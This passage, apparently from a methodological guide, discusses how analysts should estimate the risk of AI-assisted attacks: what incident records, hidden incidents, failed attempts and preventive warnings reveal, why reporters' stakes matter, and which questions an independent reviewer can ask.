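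All of this assumes that conditions have stayed the same. If attackers have had capable AI agents for only the last two of the 20 years, only those two years are evidence about the risk with AI. The upper limit is then 1.5 attacks a year, which rules out very little.

Hidden incidents make the record weaker evidence still. If outsiders would notice only 30% of attacks, 20 years without a known attack provide as much evidence as six years in which every attack would be noticed, and the upper limit rises from 0.15 to 0.5 attacks a year. Gambit discovered the Mexican breach because it came across the attackers' conversations with Claude online. If the attackers had been more careful, investigators might have found the theft without learning that AI was involved. A large epidemic would be much harder to miss, although people might not realise that someone had caused it.

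Failed attempts are often the best evidence available. The attacker in Monterrey never interfered with the water supply, so the case doesn't count as a completed attack. But it shows that someone got into the office network, found the route to the equipment and was stopped there. With ten such cases, an analyst would learn a lot about the step that failed.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A predicted harm may also fail to happen because people acted on the prediction. Before the 2024 election, sixteen American states passed laws on the use of AI in campaigns, and a federal agency gave election officials a toolkit, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the election. Little deception followed, which is consistent with a forecast that put the chance of serious deception at 30% without new defences and 5% with them.

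That defence works only if the forecaster gave both numbers beforehand. Otherwise, anyone can explain away a failed prediction by crediting the warning. Looking at places that took fewer precautions also helps. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that, as far as its writers knew, AI misinformation had much less effect than feared in every country that had voted in 2024. American state laws are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the effect was smaller than feared.

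Warnings can also do harm. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute report on AI and elections, argues that alarm about AI could lead to poor policy and reduce people's trust in democracy. An analyst who raises an estimate "to be safe" should take those harms into account.

### Asking someone uninvolved

The people who report on these events usually have a stake in them. Anthropic sells the model that the attackers used, Gambit and Dragos sell protection against such attacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan had a published prediction to defend. Having a stake doesn't make their findings wrong. People who build scenarios have similar stakes, and may not notice which assumptions they have stopped questioning.

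A reviewer should have no part in the project and nothing to gain from a high or low result. The analyst should hand over the scenario without its final number, so that the reviewer can't work backward from it. The reviewer then rebuilds one branch from scratch and names the assumption that would change the result most if it were wrong. If the budget allows for two reviewers, the analyst can ask one to argue that the estimate is too high and the other that it is too low.

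They can start with these questions:

| Subject | Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Who would do this, and why not something easier? | "Bad actors", with no comparison of their options |
| Motive | Where does the attempt rate come from? | Everyone capable counts as an attacker, or no past attempts means a rate of zero |
| Obstacles | What must the attacker still do after getting the AI's help? | The scenario ends with an answer on a screen |
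| Obstacles | How old is the evidence for each obstacle? | An old model's failure is the only reason for a probability near zero |
| Obstacles | Could one skill decide several steps? | The analyst multiplies the steps like coin tosses |
| Adoption | Who has to be using the AI before harm is possible? | A survey of ordinary businesses sets the date for a single attacker |
| Adoption | Does the AI improve a step that was holding attackers back? | Cheaper production counts as more harm, with nothing about distribution |
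| Defence | Who will respond, and how quickly? | Defences never change, or "society will adapt" without a name or a date |
| Defence | Where do attackers go when a defence works? | Every blocked attack disappears from the total |
| Timing | How long after the capability could harm begin? | Both have the same date |
| Timing | What would halve the estimate, and what would double it? | Every possible event supports the current number |
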